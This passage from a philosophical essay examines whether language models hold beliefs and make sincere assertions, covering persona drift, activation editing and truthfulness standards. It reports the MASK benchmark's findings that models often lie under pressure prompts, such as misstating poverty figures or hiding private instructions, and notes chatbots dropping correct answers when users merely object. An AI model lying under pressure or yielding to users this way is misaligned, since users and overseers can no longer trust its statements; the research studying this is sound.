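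This shows that more than text can connect one step with the next. But when a conversation moves to another server, operators usually don't copy the stored keys and values, because it costs too much. The new server rebuilds them by running the model over the transcript, so only text passes between the servers, as Birch says. The reply still holds because the same weights turn the same text into practically the same activations, including those for "rabbit". The transcript therefore preserves far more for the model than it would for a new doctor. Beckmann and Butlin leave open whether the rebuilt states belong to the old instance or to a successor, but the difference seems small for belief. If a woman woke every morning with all her beliefs rebuilt exactly as they had been, her friends could still predict her, argue with her and complain about her inconsistencies.

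After a switch to a different model, however, the new model can't use the old keys and values. It computes its own from the transcript, and it might finish the line with "grew into a lifelong habit". Beckmann and Butlin conclude that a new mind has taken over, which favours the instance over the thread. Their example works well because a transcript leaves out a half-formed plan. It is less persuasive for beliefs about what the user has said, since the new model can read that she lives in Lhasa. The models' changing secrets in Twenty Questions also suggest that the streams don't always carry what one might expect.

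### Personas as believers

Instances can also be incoherent. Beckmann and Butlin report that Chalmers regularly hears from people convinced they have awakened a conscious being in a chatbot, and that he proposes calling this being Aura. They describe an experiment in which a long conversation gradually led Qwen 3 32B to behave like Aura. The researchers had already mapped the activations that accompany 275 roles. The main direction in this map ran from roles such as teacher and librarian to roles such as ghost and demon. During the conversation, Qwen's activations drifted away from the teacher and librarian end. When the researchers adjusted the activations to stop the drift, the Aura-like talk disappeared.

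In a similar conversation, Beckmann and Butlin then edited the stored keys and values for Qwen's own earlier words, moving them about 15% towards the assistant without changing the text. When asked who it was, Qwen called itself a "ghost in the machine" all ten times without the edit and a language model all ten times with it. On 12 further questions, the edit lowered its average score from 5.5 to 2.1 on a scale from 0 (assistant) to 9 (Aura). The experiment was small, but it suggests that a persona lasts partly because the model attends to its own earlier states.

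One could therefore say that the persona within an instance holds the beliefs, so a conversation that drifts from the assistant to Aura contains two believers in succession. The advantage of this view is that each believer has a fairly coherent set of beliefs and values. The case of Phineas Gage counts against it. After an iron rod went through his brain, his friends said he was "no longer Gage", yet hardly anyone thinks a new person literally replaced him. Aura, like Gage after the accident, has access to what came before, so if it were a new believer, it would begin its existence with somebody else's memories. The persona may also be intermittent, since in another small test the state that marks it seemed to be active only while Qwen was writing, and not while Qwen processed the user's messages.

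The other possibility is the persona across instances, a single Aura or a single assistant that appears wherever the same model adopts that character. Suppose a user loses her account, opens a new one and gets the model to become Aura again. No memory or intention passes between the conversations, so only similarity and shared machinery unite them, though it is natural to say that she has found the Aura she knew. The view also needs personas to have real boundaries. Otherwise, there would be no fact about whether this was Aura again or only something similar. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) notes that Beckmann and Butlin themselves regard the evidence for such boundaries as preliminary. And if developers trained away every persona except the assistant, this candidate would be hard to tell apart from the model.

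On these views, some characters a model plays would not be believers. Beckmann and Butlin cite research in which models that convincingly played historical figures still represented true and false claims internally much as before. Training that made a model broadly malicious changed those representations more. The Victorian cook who answers a question about water is therefore probably a role the assistant plays. If a probe classifies the cook's "No" as false while the model is writing it, any belief involved belongs to the assistant.

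### Contradictory beliefs in separate conversations

If the assistant is one believer across all its conversations, it seems to have contradicted itself about water. Beckmann and Butlin consider a harder case. Two users talk to Aura at the same time. One credibly reports an event that happened after its training ended, and the other credibly reports something inconsistent with that event. A single mind may then believe both p and not-p. They reply that such a mind has many independent branches with a common starting point, and that this is no stranger than a person who believes different things at different times. In both cases, different experiences explain the different beliefs.

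The comparison is imperfect, because a woman who changed her mind at forty no longer believes what she did at twenty, whereas Aura holds both beliefs at once and may be using them to advise two people. Still, contradictory beliefs are a problem in one person partly because she could use them together, for instance by making a plan that works only if both are true. No single branch of Aura can do this, because none has access to both beliefs. If the system copied notes from one conversation into the other, a branch would have access to both, and Aura would have to give up at least one of the beliefs.

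The drawback of this defence is that "Aura believes p" is true or false only relative to a particular conversation. So for what Aura learns from its users, calling it one believer adds little to talking about two instances.

It also doesn't excuse the two answers about water. The users on Monday and Tuesday typed the same question into fresh conversations, so nothing they said explains why the answers differed. If the model answered at once, only the random draw differed, and a person who reversed her view overnight with as little reason would be wavering. If the model wrote out its reasoning first, it may have considered different things on the two days. That is more like having different experiences, but each consideration came up by chance, and the model could have produced either one on either day.

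### A character that exists in the conversation

Keeling and Street think Birch looked in the wrong place, because a character such as a chatbot companion exists in the conversation, not inside any network. On their view, the user and the model create the character together, each anticipating what the other will do. It counts as having beliefs if attributing them to it predicts the conversation better than any description of chips and neurons could, which is Dennett's standard for a real pattern. Because the pattern is in the conversation, it can survive a change of server or even of model. Keeling and Street argue that this view is plausible but don't claim to show that Dennett's standard is correct.

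They test the idea on a game of Dungeons & Dragons in which Roberta plays the Ruthless Queen and Callum plays Cadenza the Bard. Knowing that the Queen can't stand interruptions helps predict what happens when Cadenza speaks out of turn. But Keeling and Street don't think the Queen has a mind, because the two players' minds explain the game more simply and robustly. They argue that a conversation with a chatbot is different and reject the suggestion that the model is just another player behind a mindless character.

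However, that suggestion seems right in some cases. Beckmann and Butlin mention a finding that a helpful assistant playing Voldemort refuses harmful requests, while a model pushed deeply enough into the part does not. Someone who knows that an assistant is playing Voldemort can predict the refusal, whereas someone who attributes Voldemort's beliefs and desires to the character would predict compliance. So in the shallow case, the character fails Keeling and Street's own test for the same reason as the Queen. In the deep case, there may no longer be a separate player whose mind would explain the behaviour better.

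The verdict on the two answers about water depends on which candidate holds the beliefs. The verdicts in the table rest on the assumptions that both answers express beliefs and that the assistant persona gave them. The last column covers a different case, in which one user asks twice in the same conversation and the system switches models in between.

| Candidate bearer | "Yes" and "No" in separate conversations | "Yes", then "No" after a switch of model |
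|---|---|---|
| Model | One bearer with contradictory beliefs | Two bearers who differ |
| Hardware | One or two bearers, depending on the machines | One or two bearers, depending on the machines |
| Instance | Two bearers who differ | Two bearers who differ |
| Thread | Two bearers who differ | One bearer whose answer changes |
| Persona within an instance | Two bearers who differ | Two bearers who differ |
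| Persona across instances | One bearer with contradictory beliefs | Two bearers who differ |
| Character in the conversation | Two bearers who differ | One bearer whose answer changes |
| Nothing that lasts (Birch) | No lasting bearer | No lasting bearer |

Unless we assume that both answers express beliefs, it may be more natural to say that the model has no settled belief than that it has two opposite ones.

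### How much depends on the conversation

Some of these differences have measurable consequences. An estimate fixed by the weights should be much the same in every conversation about the same facts, while one formed during a conversation should vary with what that conversation contains.

Smolin and Wilder tested this on two models, Gemma 12B and DeepSeek 3.2, in the three domains where they had inferred a single number behind a model's answers. In each domain, they asked each model to reason about 30 cases, such as how likely a particular player was to be the werewolf, and sampled five separate pieces of reasoning per case. They then continued each piece five times, asking for a probability each time, which gave 750 probabilities per model in each domain.

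The measure of interest is the share of the variation that depends on which piece of reasoning came first:

share = B / (B + W)

B is the variance between the average answers that follow different pieces of reasoning, and W is the variance among answers that follow the same one. If the averages have a standard deviation of 0.1, and so do the answers after each piece of reasoning, then B and W are both 0.01 and the share is one half. Smolin and Wilder typically found shares of about one half.

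Much therefore depends on what a model happens to have written earlier in the conversation, but the weights matter too. The researchers also used answers that followed one piece of reasoning to predict answers that followed a different piece of reasoning about the same case. These predictions were still more accurate than guessing, though usually by a smaller margin than when the reasoning was the same. Smolin and Wilder conclude that instances with the same weights tend to have similar beliefs and that it is sometimes useful to distinguish them.

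The figure of one half covers only the variation within a case, not how much a model's estimates differ from one patient or player to another. The five continuations were separate runs with a shared past, so the experiment shows the influence of that past but doesn't follow a single believer through a conversation. Giving the same reasoning to a different model would be a useful test. If its probabilities matched the first model's, the estimate would depend mainly on the text, as one would expect if threads or characters held the beliefs. Otherwise, the weights would matter more.

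### What a change of identity leaves alone

Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, gave eight models two surveys based on research into people's worldviews. One has 18 items about whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive. The other has 42 questions on topics such as human nature, knowledge and authority, with 119 possible positions. The models took both surveys with no system prompt and again after one sentence assigning them an identity: an AI agent, a philosopher, a tax accountant, or a tax accountant who helps clients evade taxes.

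The identities barely changed the models' general outlook. In the first survey, the AI agent and the philosopher had no effect on any of the four scores. The accountants had small effects, and models in the role of the one who helps evade taxes described the world as less good and less safe but more alive. (Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to take the survey in that role.) The second survey was more sensitive. The philosopher identity moved models towards a spiritual view of reality, the law-abiding accountant moved them towards hierarchical authority, and the accountant who helps evade taxes changed the most positions.

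These results count against treating each one-line identity as a separate believer with its own view of the world. The stable outlook could belong to the model, or to an assistant persona that plays the accountant as it played Voldemort, and the surveys can't distinguish the two. The positions that did change may simply be part of the performance. Survey answers are stated views, and Lopez-Sola and colleagues say it still needs to be investigated whether these views correspond to internal representations that guide behaviour elsewhere.

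A longer conversation history affected the scores more than a label did. Six of the models each held open-ended, 60-message conversations with a copy of themselves, then took the surveys again with the conversation still in the context. Their average scores rose on all four scales of the first survey. If these scores reflect beliefs, some of a model's most general beliefs can differ between conversations, which favours the view that the instance or the thread holds them.

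Lopez-Sola and colleagues also compared the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 70B with its post-trained descendant. The pretrained version's answers about how good, safe and alive the world is were within the human range. The post-trained version described the world as clearly less good, safe and alive, but no less enticing. A single pair of models doesn't show what post-training usually does or which part of it caused the change. The pretrained version's answers may also reflect the mixture of people whose writing it learned to continue, in which case post-training could have created an outlook where there was none.

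Post-training changes the weights, so the two versions of Llama are strictly two models, and if the model is what holds beliefs, the post-trained version is a new believer. That doesn't fit well with how people talk about Claude or ChatGPT keeping or changing its opinions between releases. *This Is So Claude!* mentions a lineage as another way of framing an AI self. A lineage could change its mind through retraining, though it would be even less unified than a model.

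### What people mean by "the model believes"

Beckmann and Butlin accept that there may be no single, clearly correct answer, and the choice can reasonably depend on what someone is trying to explain. "The model believes that Paris is the capital of France" fits the model itself, because training put the information in the weights and it appears in nearly every conversation. "It believes I live in Lhasa" fits the instance, or the thread if the system has changed models since the user mentioned Lhasa. A user who wants the chatbot to stand by what it said ten minutes ago is also treating the thread as the believer. "Claude believes that animal welfare is important" fits the persona across instances, provided that the view belongs to the assistant's character and disappears when the model becomes Aura. "The cook believes that cold water freezes first" describes a character, usually without implying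 that anything actually holds the belief, as with a remark about someone in a novel. None of these examples fits the hardware.

By this standard, the opposite answers about water raise a question about the model or its assistant persona. They are poorly described as two well-behaved instances holding different opinions, because neither user had told the chatbot anything that would give its instance a reason to differ. If Monday's user had pasted in a report of an experiment in which the hot water froze first, the resulting belief would have belonged to that instance or its thread, and Tuesday's "No" would not have contradicted it.

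## Whether AI outputs are assertions that express beliefs

A chatbot could believe that hot water can freeze faster than cold, but if a user asks whether it can, the chatbot's "Yes" might still not express that belief. Similarly, a woman who knows that it is raining might say "It is raining" only to test a microphone, without telling anyone about the weather. The chatbot's "Yes" would express its belief only if it were a sincere assertion. On most accounts, an assertion requires meaningful words, an intention to convey something by them, and a commitment that others can hold the speaker to. To be sincere, the speaker must also believe what she says.

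Chatbots appear to assert things, and Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, give three reasons to take that appearance seriously. First, people keep using chatbots partly because the answers are often informative, so informing people is arguably part of what chatbots are for. Second, users distinguish between a chatbot's modes, so a false sentence worries them in a factual answer but not in a short story. Third, chatbots do much of what people expect of someone who has made a claim, such as defending it, giving reasons for it, and withdrawing it when someone shows that it is wrong.

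### Whether the words mean anything

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, deny that a model's sentences reach even the first condition. Their argument has two premises:

1. An expression has a meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces it has suitable intentions.
2. Language models cannot have those intentions.

To support the first premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that Sita mistakes a cricket bat stuck in a window for the animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else sees what it is and assumes she means the cricket bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that she said something false, so what she said must depend on which kind of bat she had in mind. They extend this point to all words, because sounds and marks mean nothing in themselves and conventions differ. For example,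 "There is something in the boot" is about a car in Britain and footwear in Canada. Something about the speaker has to settle which convention applies. It is enough that Sita has a separate concept for each kind of bat and that one of them leads her to speak, even without a conscious plan.

To support the second premise, they point out that a model's software turns "bat" into the same list of numbers whether the text is about caves or cricket. The same type of network can also learn from proteins or images, and nothing in its numbers marks them as words. They argue that if the model intends anything, it intends to predict tokens, because training rewards it for prediction.

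The point about "bat" is true only of the first step. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (Arai and Tsugawa, 2024) describes how networks of this type adjust their representation of a word to its context, so the activations for "bat" can later differ between the cave and the cricket pitch. Claude also formed a state representing "rabbit" before it wrote its rhyme. That state resembles the implicit intention that Hattiangadi and Schoubye require, because it helped to cause the words, though it may have represented the word and not the animal. They object that any set of numbers has infinitely many possible interpretations, but so does any pattern of firing neurons. If some theory of representation determines what a person's neurons represent, they need a reason why it can't do the same for activations.

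Other critics dispute the first premise, arguing that meaning comes from public language. Suppose Lucy, who has never heard of Peano, reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. When she repeats the claim, she says something false about Peano, since the proof was Gödel's. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that Lucy can refer to Peano because she got the name from people who used it for him, and that a model gets its words in the same way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply with the philosopher Saul Kripke's condition that a person who picks up a name must intend to use it as others do. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark is no longer using it to talk about the emperor. However, training may substitute for this intention in a model, since it penalises departures from the way people use the name.

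Lederman and Mahowald compare a model to a photocopier, which intends nothing but still produces meaningful copies. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that copies have meaning but deny that a model preserves it. They imagine people who speak English*, a language with the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If these people had written the same texts as English speakers, a model trained on those texts would have the same weights and produce the same sentences, so its output isn't sensitive to meaning. But a photocopier in that world would also print the same pages, and those pages would mean something in English*. The thought experiment therefore can't show that a model's output is meaningless. A better objection is that a model writes new sentences, which aren't copies of an original. Yet the conventions of English also apply to new sentences, at least where context settles what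 ambiguous words mean.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain the apparent meaning of chatbot outputs as pretence. They compare it to the "ersatz" meaning a passer-by might give an ant's trail in the sand that happened to look like an English sentence. They allow that people can gain knowledge by reading chatbots this way. The comparison omits an important difference, since a chatbot, unlike the ant, can answer follow-up questions.

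Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, replies that a speaker's intentions explain only part of language. If someone absent-mindedly scribbles "It's raining" and a passer-by takes the note as information about the weather, the note has done what such sentences do. Arai and Tsugawa prefer the philosopher Robert Brandom's theory, which grounds meaning in the norms of inference among language users. For example, "Paris is the capital of France" supports "Paris is in France" and excludes "Lyon is the capital". This theory lets Arai and Tsugawa leave open whether models have intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye criticize a related theory, objecting that an electrical circuit can follow the same pattern as the word "and" without meaning anything. The objection is fair when applied to a pattern alone, but weaker when applied to a sentence that people use, correct and draw conclusions from.

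The public-language reply makes it plausible that an AI's "Yes" means yes, but it doesn't show that anyone has asserted it. The sentences in a phrase book are also meaningful, and nobody is asserting them.

### Intention and commitment

On Paul Grice's classic account, a speaker means something only if she intends her hearer to form a belief, intends him to recognise that intention, and intends this recognition to be part of his reason for forming the belief. In 2024, Williams and Bayne described models' ability to reason about other minds as brittle at best, so the models of that time probably had no such intentions. Toddlers don't have them either, but as Leighton notes, a two-year-old who points at a cookie and says "want" communicates perfectly well.

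Some evidence suggests that language models have simpler intentions. Eric Todd and his colleagues found internal states in language models that seem to stand for a task, such as translating into Spanish, and could start or interrupt the task by altering those states. Such a state guides what the model does, as an intention would. But a model could intend to translate something without intending to tell anybody anything.

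Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, treat assertion as a social practice. They require that a speaker's outputs have the function of describing how things are, and that the agents it deals with can sanction it. A base model fails the first requirement. A model that developers have trained further for correctness may meet it, but still fails the second. A speaker is open to sanction if people keep track of its credibility, if it is sensitive to their doing so, and if losing credibility is bad for it. Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer with a button for reporting wrong readings, which cleans and recalibrates itself after enough complaints. It meets the first two of these conditions, but it has no interests that losing credibility could harm, and nobody would say that it asserts the temperature. They see little reason to think that current chatbots have interests either, since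 that would probably require being conscious or caring about something.

Williams and Bayne again reply by comparing chatbots to toddlers. A small child who has been to the zoo may answer a question about her day with "Zoo!" Losing credibility isn't bad for her in any robust sense, and she may only half understand the words. Williams and Bayne call this proto-assertion, which is to assertion roughly what toddling is to walking, and they place chatbots in the same category. A thermometer doesn't belong there because it can't explain or defend its readings. Mitchell Green and Jan Michel object that asserting, like promising and betting, is not a matter of degree. That seems too strict about children, who become speakers gradually.

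Leighton usefully distinguishes responding to norms from owning them. A chatbot that corrects itself when a user points out a mistake responds to the norms of assertion. To own them, it would have to treat its claims as commitments for which it is accountable. He thinks models respond to the norms but don't own them. Accountability also requires the speaker to still be there when someone challenges the claim. A chatbot can retract or defend what it said earlier in a conversation, but in a new conversation, without saved notes, it has only the user's word for what it said.

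### Whether the developer is the one speaking

The commitment behind a machine's statement may belong to someone other than the machine. Philip Nickel compares machine speech to that of an eight-year-old whose father sends her to buy flour. She says the words, but her father is responsible for the request. On this proxy view, a chatbot's "Yes" would be an assertion by the company behind it.

This works when an organisation has endorsed the outputs in advance, as when a police department uses an AI system to issue traffic fines. It works badly for a general chatbot, because nobody at the company has seen the sentence about hot water, and some of the staff may think it false. Williams and Bayne report a further problem raised by Butlin and Viebahn. A proxy who reads from a script only passes on someone else's assertion, but one who chooses her own words makes her own assertions about what her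 employer thinks. A chatbot chooses its words, so if it is a proxy, it resembles the second kind, and the questions about its own intentions and commitments remain.

In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr (2025) also argues that proxy accounts leave a gap in responsibility. He finds that the chatbot itself seems to be the best candidate for responsibility, so either chatbots don't speak at all or people have to broaden their notion of responsibility. But a company can be responsible for an output without having asserted it, just as a manufacturer is responsible for a faulty ladder.

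Another proposal is that users play a game of make-believe in which the chatbot is a character who asserts things. Williams and Bayne object that, on this view, calculators differ from chatbots only in being worse props for the game. Unlike a chatbot, a calculator can't explain why it gave an answer, and this difference doesn't depend on anyone's imagination.

### Five ways to write the same sentence

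Even if chatbots can assert, many of their sentences are not assertions. A chatbot might write "Hot water can freeze faster than cold" to answer a user's question, as a character's line in a story, or in a debate speech a student requested. It might also write the sentence partway through its reasoning about the question, or as its conclusion.

Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants its model to think and behave, distinguishes sincere from performative assertions. A sincere assertion is a genuine first-person claim that something is true. A performative assertion is one that both speaker and audience know doesn't directly express the speaker's own view. Anthropic applies its honesty norms only to sincere assertions, so Claude doesn't lie when it writes a line for a Victorian cook or a persuasive speech. At most, the cook's line is evidence of what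 the model takes a Victorian cook to think, and the speech is evidence of what arguments it considers persuasive.

The sentence in the middle of the reasoning is harder to classify. Someone working on a problem on scrap paper may write down an idea to see where it leads and cross it out two lines later. Under the constitution, Claude's reasoning can likewise be exploratory, but it should be continuous with the final response. If the reasoning ended with "so the cold water freezes first" and the answer said the opposite, the user would have good reason to doubt that the answer was sincere. Final conclusions and direct answers given without reasoning are normally the best candidates for expressions of belief. Even a conclusion may be conditional, if the user asked what would follow from assumptions the model doesn't share.

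This distinction depends on what both parties know, but sometimes a third person reads or hears the text. The student knows the speech isn't the chatbot's opinion, while the audience may not know that a chatbot wrote it. If the speech contains an invented statistic, the student deceives the audience by delivering it. The chatbot has helped, as a human speechwriter would have, though it is less clear that it has lied to anyone.

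### Truthfulness and honesty

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, separate two standards that people often run together. In simplified form, for every statement S:

- A system is truthful if, whenever it states S, S is true.
- It is honest if, whenever it states S, it believes S.
- It is undeluded if, whenever it believes S, S is true.

An honest system with accurate beliefs is truthful. An honest system with false beliefs is not, and neither is a well-informed liar. A system could in principle be truthful but dishonest if it tried to deceive people and was wrong about the facts, so that its statements happened to be true, but it would need extraordinary luck to keep that up. Evans and colleagues ask for truthfulness only to a high degree, because nobody can make many statements without ever being wrong.

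"Truthful AI" recommends that regulators and developers aim for truthfulness before honesty, partly because anyone can check a statement against the world without deciding what it would mean for the system to believe it. Honesty also leaves a loophole, because a system rewarded both for being honest and for saying something false can do both by coming to believe the falsehood. A shop's chatbot that sincerely believed the shop's freezers never break down would be honest, but it would still mislead customers. Since nobody always knows what is true, the paper proposes that systems avoid negligent falsehoods, which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have recognised this.

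Evans and colleagues also define an AI "lie" without mentioning belief, as a false statement that is strategically selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no selection for truth. One can test for this by asking what the chatbot would have said in other circumstances. If it would have praised the freezers whether or not they were reliable, but not if praise had been bad for sales, the praise is a lie in this sense. This definition is useful to a regulator, who cares about the harm, but one can't use it to determine whether the chatbot contradicted its own view.

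### Measuring lies

To test whether a model contradicts its own view, researchers must first establish that view. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) did this in *The MASK Benchmark* with about 1,500 examples written mostly by people. Each example pairs a proposition that has a known answer, such as the US poverty rate in 2020 (11.4%), with a pressure prompt that gives the model a reason to say something false about it. In an invented case, the model is press officer to a politician who claims to have almost ended poverty, and a journalist asks it for the figure.

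MASK asks the model about the same proposition three times, in separate prompts without pressure, and adds two indirect questions if the proposition is a yes-or-no matter. If the answers agree, MASK counts them as the model's belief. A second language model works out what each reply says about the proposition, and a program compares the results. MASK records a lie if the statement under pressure differs from the belief, and separately records an inaccuracy if the belief differs from the known answer. The prompts contain no supposed new evidence, since that could change the model's belief, and no obvious fiction.

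*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), a later study that uses MASK, lists six kinds of pressure prompt.

 

Some of the study's scenarios tempt the model to misstate a well-known fact or to hide from the user something in its private instructions. In others, the model is asked to stand by an earlier falsehood, invent statistics, continue a draft that contains falsehoods, or write disinformation.

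Ren and colleagues tested 30 models, all from early 2025 or before. Among the ten leading models with listed rates, the share of examples with a lie ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. None of these models was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases, because models also often evaded the question or had no consistent belief. Models trained with more computing power were more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60). Developers have since replaced these models, so the rates are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The opposite correlations still show why a test of factual knowledge can't replace a test of honesty.

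MASK records "no belief" rather than a lie when a model makes a false statement but its answers without pressure are inconsistent. This follows from the ordinary definition of lying, since nobody can contradict a view she doesn't have, and a false claim made without any view is closer to bluffing or indifference to truth. But the rule can favor a model that lies more often about what it believes, because the honesty score is 1 minus the share of all examples with a lie. A model that has consistent beliefs on 900 of 1,000 examples and lies on 450 scores 55%. One that has consistent beliefs on only 300 and lies on 200 scores 80%, although it lies on two-thirds of the examples where it has a belief, compared with half for the first model. Larger models gave consistent answers more often, so part of their lower honesty scores may come from having more beliefs to contradict.

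The recorded lies may also not be sincere assertions. A model that plays a press officer may be performing a role its user gave it, and some of the prompts call for text that would deceive other readers, not the user. Adding an instruction to be honest and truthful raised the honesty score of one small model, Llama-2-7B, by 12.2%, which suggests that some of the false statements depended on what the prompt seemed to require. Ren and colleagues reply in part with a follow-up test. They took GPT-4o out of its role and asked about its earlier statements, and its reports of whether it had lied matched MASK's verdicts in 83.6% of the clear cases. This shows that the model could recognise the falsehoods afterwards, but it is weaker evidence that it recognised them while writing, because it could have checked the statements afresh when asked. A reading from a reliable truth probe, taken while the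 model wrote the false statement, would be better evidence.

### "But I have no beliefs"

Some chatbots answer a question and then add that, as AI systems, they have no beliefs. The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed a similar puzzle. "It is raining, but I don't believe it is raining" sounds absurd, although it could be true, since rain doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs. A common explanation is that someone who asserts something presents herself as believing it, so the second half of the sentence denies the belief that the first half conveyed.

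A chatbot that says "Hot water can freeze faster than cold, but I have no beliefs" implies that it doesn't believe what it has just said, yet few users find this absurd. Some may not regard the chatbot as asserting anything. A road sign that read "Bridge closed. This sign has no beliefs" would be odd but not self-defeating, because nobody thinks the sign is the speaker. Other users may hear the answer as a report of what scientists say, as when a newsreader passes on a story without vouching for it. Still others may take "beliefs" to mean conscious convictions, in which case the chatbot could lack beliefs but still have a belief*, which requires only dispositions to behave and to draw conclusions.

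If "belief" just means taking something to be true, a chatbot that sincerely asserted the disclaimer "I have no beliefs" would be saying something false, because the assertion would itself express a belief. The sentence could still be true if the chatbot produced it without sincerely asserting it, as a tape recorder would. Either way, the disclaimer is poor evidence of whether the chatbot has beliefs, because developers can train a model to say it or to say the opposite. How the chatbot treats hot water elsewhere, such as when it advises someone who needs ice quickly, is more informative.

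A disclaimer about only one claim would be more worrying. If a chatbot said "Hot water can freeze faster than cold, but I don't believe that" and added no such disclaimer to its claims about Paris, the user would have reason to ask whether the context contained an instruction to make the claim about water.

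## Whether AI beliefs aim at truth

If hot water can't freeze faster than cold, a chatbot that says it can has told its user something false. If the chatbot also believes what it said, its false belief is a second mistake. Assuming or imagining something false need not be a mistake. A student who assumes in a calculation that water has no viscosity makes no mistake, and neither does a novelist who imagines a lake that boils at midnight. Philosophers often explain the difference between belief and these other attitudes by saying that belief aims at truth. Some of them think that nothing without this aim could be a belief, and it is far from obvious that anything in a language model has it.

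### What the phrase has meant

The philosopher Bernard Williams meant three fairly modest things by saying that beliefs aim at truth. Beliefs can be true or false, to believe something is to believe that it is true, and a person who says "I believe it's raining" implies that it is raining. He also argued that people can't believe things at will. If someone offers a woman a million pounds to believe that it is raining in Lima, she can say that it is, picture the wet streets or hire a hypnotist, but she can't simply decide to believe it. If she could, she would know that she was able to form the belief whether or not it was raining, and she couldn't then regard it as her view of the weather in Lima. But she might form the belief and forget how she did it, so the argument shows at most that nobody can hold a belief while seeing it as something they chose regardless of the truth.

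David Velleman argues that an attitude is a belief only if something in the person tends to form and revise it so that it comes out true. This could be a deliberate effort to find out the truth, or a part of the mind that works without the person noticing. Velleman uses this condition to separate belief from imagining. A child who pretends to be an elephant treats it as true that she is one, and acts on it by swinging her arm like a trunk. On Velleman's account, she is only imagining this, because nothing in her tends to correct the idea when it is false. She keeps playing even though she can see that she has no trunk.

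Ralph Wedgwood stated the idea as the norm that a belief is correct if and only if the proposition believed is true. A reasonable belief can be incorrect, as when a man reads a misprinted timetable and believes that his train leaves at nine when it leaves at eight. If he had instead believed that it left at eight because eight was his lucky number, his belief would have been correct but unreasonable. Wedgwood takes the truth norm to be fundamental and thinks it explains why people should believe what their evidence supports. The norm doesn't require anyone to believe every truth, so a person who has no view about how many bricks are in her neighbour's wall doesn't violate it.

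Nishi Shah started from how people deliberate about what to believe. A woman who wonders whether to believe that her brother stole the money ends up wondering whether he stole it. Believing him innocent would make Christmas more pleasant, but that doesn't help her answer the question. It could count if she were deciding whether to imagine his innocence or assume it for the sake of argument. Shah explained this difference by proposing that the truth norm is part of the concept of belief, so anyone who asks what to believe already accepts that a false belief would be incorrect.

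Shah thinks that Velleman's account cannot explain this. Wishful thinkers have real beliefs, so belief can require only a tendency towards truth that is weak enough to allow wishful thinking. A tendency that weak could explain why the woman gives the pleasant Christmas little weight when she deliberates, but not why she gives it none.

Shah's test is hard to apply to chatbots because they can easily produce the words of such deliberation. If a model's written reasoning shifts from whether a claim is true to what the user would like to hear, the model may only be working out what to say, as a press officer does without changing her beliefs.

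### A clock, a clockmaker and a shadow

The word "aim" has several senses that are easy to confuse. A clockmaker aims to build a clock that shows the right time, in the sense that she has this goal in mind and adjusts the works when the clock runs slow. The clock has no goals, but its function is to show the right time, so it is defective if it runs an hour slow. A woman in a garden might also tell the time by the shadow of a tree and find that it was ten minutes out. She is judging the shadow by a standard of accuracy, but the shadow isn't defective when it falls short, because showing the right time isn't its function.

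Whether AI beliefs aim at truth depends on whether truth is a standard for something inside the model, either in the way that the right time is a standard for a clock or in some stronger way. People can assess a chatbot's answers as true or false, but they can also assess the sentences in an encyclopedia, which has no beliefs. The developers may also aim at truth, but that alone doesn't give the model an aim, just as a travel writer's hope of finding good hotels doesn't give her guidebook one.

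### The argument from the truth norm

One argument against AI belief uses the norm as a premise:

1. Nothing is a belief unless the truth norm governs it.
2. For the norm to govern a state, it is not enough that people can assess the state as true or false.
3. People can assess the states of a language model as true or false, but the norm doesn't govern them in any further way.
4. So language models have no beliefs.

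The shadow supports the second premise. The third premise is hard to judge until someone explains what it means for a norm to govern belief. It could mean that the believer accepts the norm, as Shah's deliberators do. It could also mean that something in the believer adjusts its attitudes to bring them closer to the truth, as Velleman suggests, or that the attitudes have the function of being true.

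The philosopher Camila Hernandez Flowerman reaches a similar conclusion. She sorts theories of belief into three groups. Some deny that belief has any norms. Others, which she calls mere constitutivist accounts, allow a norm only in a trivial or purely conceptual sense. Normativist accounts give the norm a stronger role. She argues that if either a mere constitutivist or a normativist account is correct, the way language models are built makes them incapable of beliefs or intentions.

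Her conclusion depends on belief having special norms, so anyone who thinks it has none can avoid it. On that view, a true belief about where the bus stops is valuable because it helps a person catch the bus, and a false one is bad because it makes her miss it. The false belief isn't wrong in any further sense, so there is nothing more for a model to lack.

The conclusion also seems harder to defend if the norm is merely conceptual. The concept of a bishop in chess includes the rule that it moves diagonally, but players can still replace a lost bishop with a button, and the rule then applies to the button. Similarly, if the concept of belief merely includes the idea that false beliefs are incorrect, a model that counted as having beliefs on other grounds, such as its behaviour or its internal representations, would automatically fall under the norm. Someone who wants to exclude models therefore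 has to find a requirement for belief, independent of the norm, that they fail.

### Dogs, babies and rabbits

If being governed by the truth norm means accepting it, the argument implies that dogs and babies, as well as chatbots, have no beliefs. A dog that saw its owner put biscuits in the cupboard scratches at the cupboard door, and most people would say that it believes the biscuits are there. Yet it has no concept of correctness and never asks itself what to believe. The same is true of a baby who pulls away a blanket to find a toy. One can reply that dogs and babies have no beliefs, and Donald Davidson denied that creatures without language have any. But that is a large concession, and it is easier to conclude that Shah described what happens when a creature with the concept of belief deliberates, and that creatures without the concept can still believe things.

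Unlike the shadow, the dog has an attitude that evidence can correct without an outside assessor. If the dog sees its owner move the biscuits to the fridge, it goes to the fridge. If governing consists of this kind of correction, the third premise becomes an empirical claim about language models, and the results so far are mixed. The base models that Imran and colleagues tested usually shifted their odds in the right direction when given evidence, but by too little. Many chatbots have abandoned correct answers when a user merely objected.

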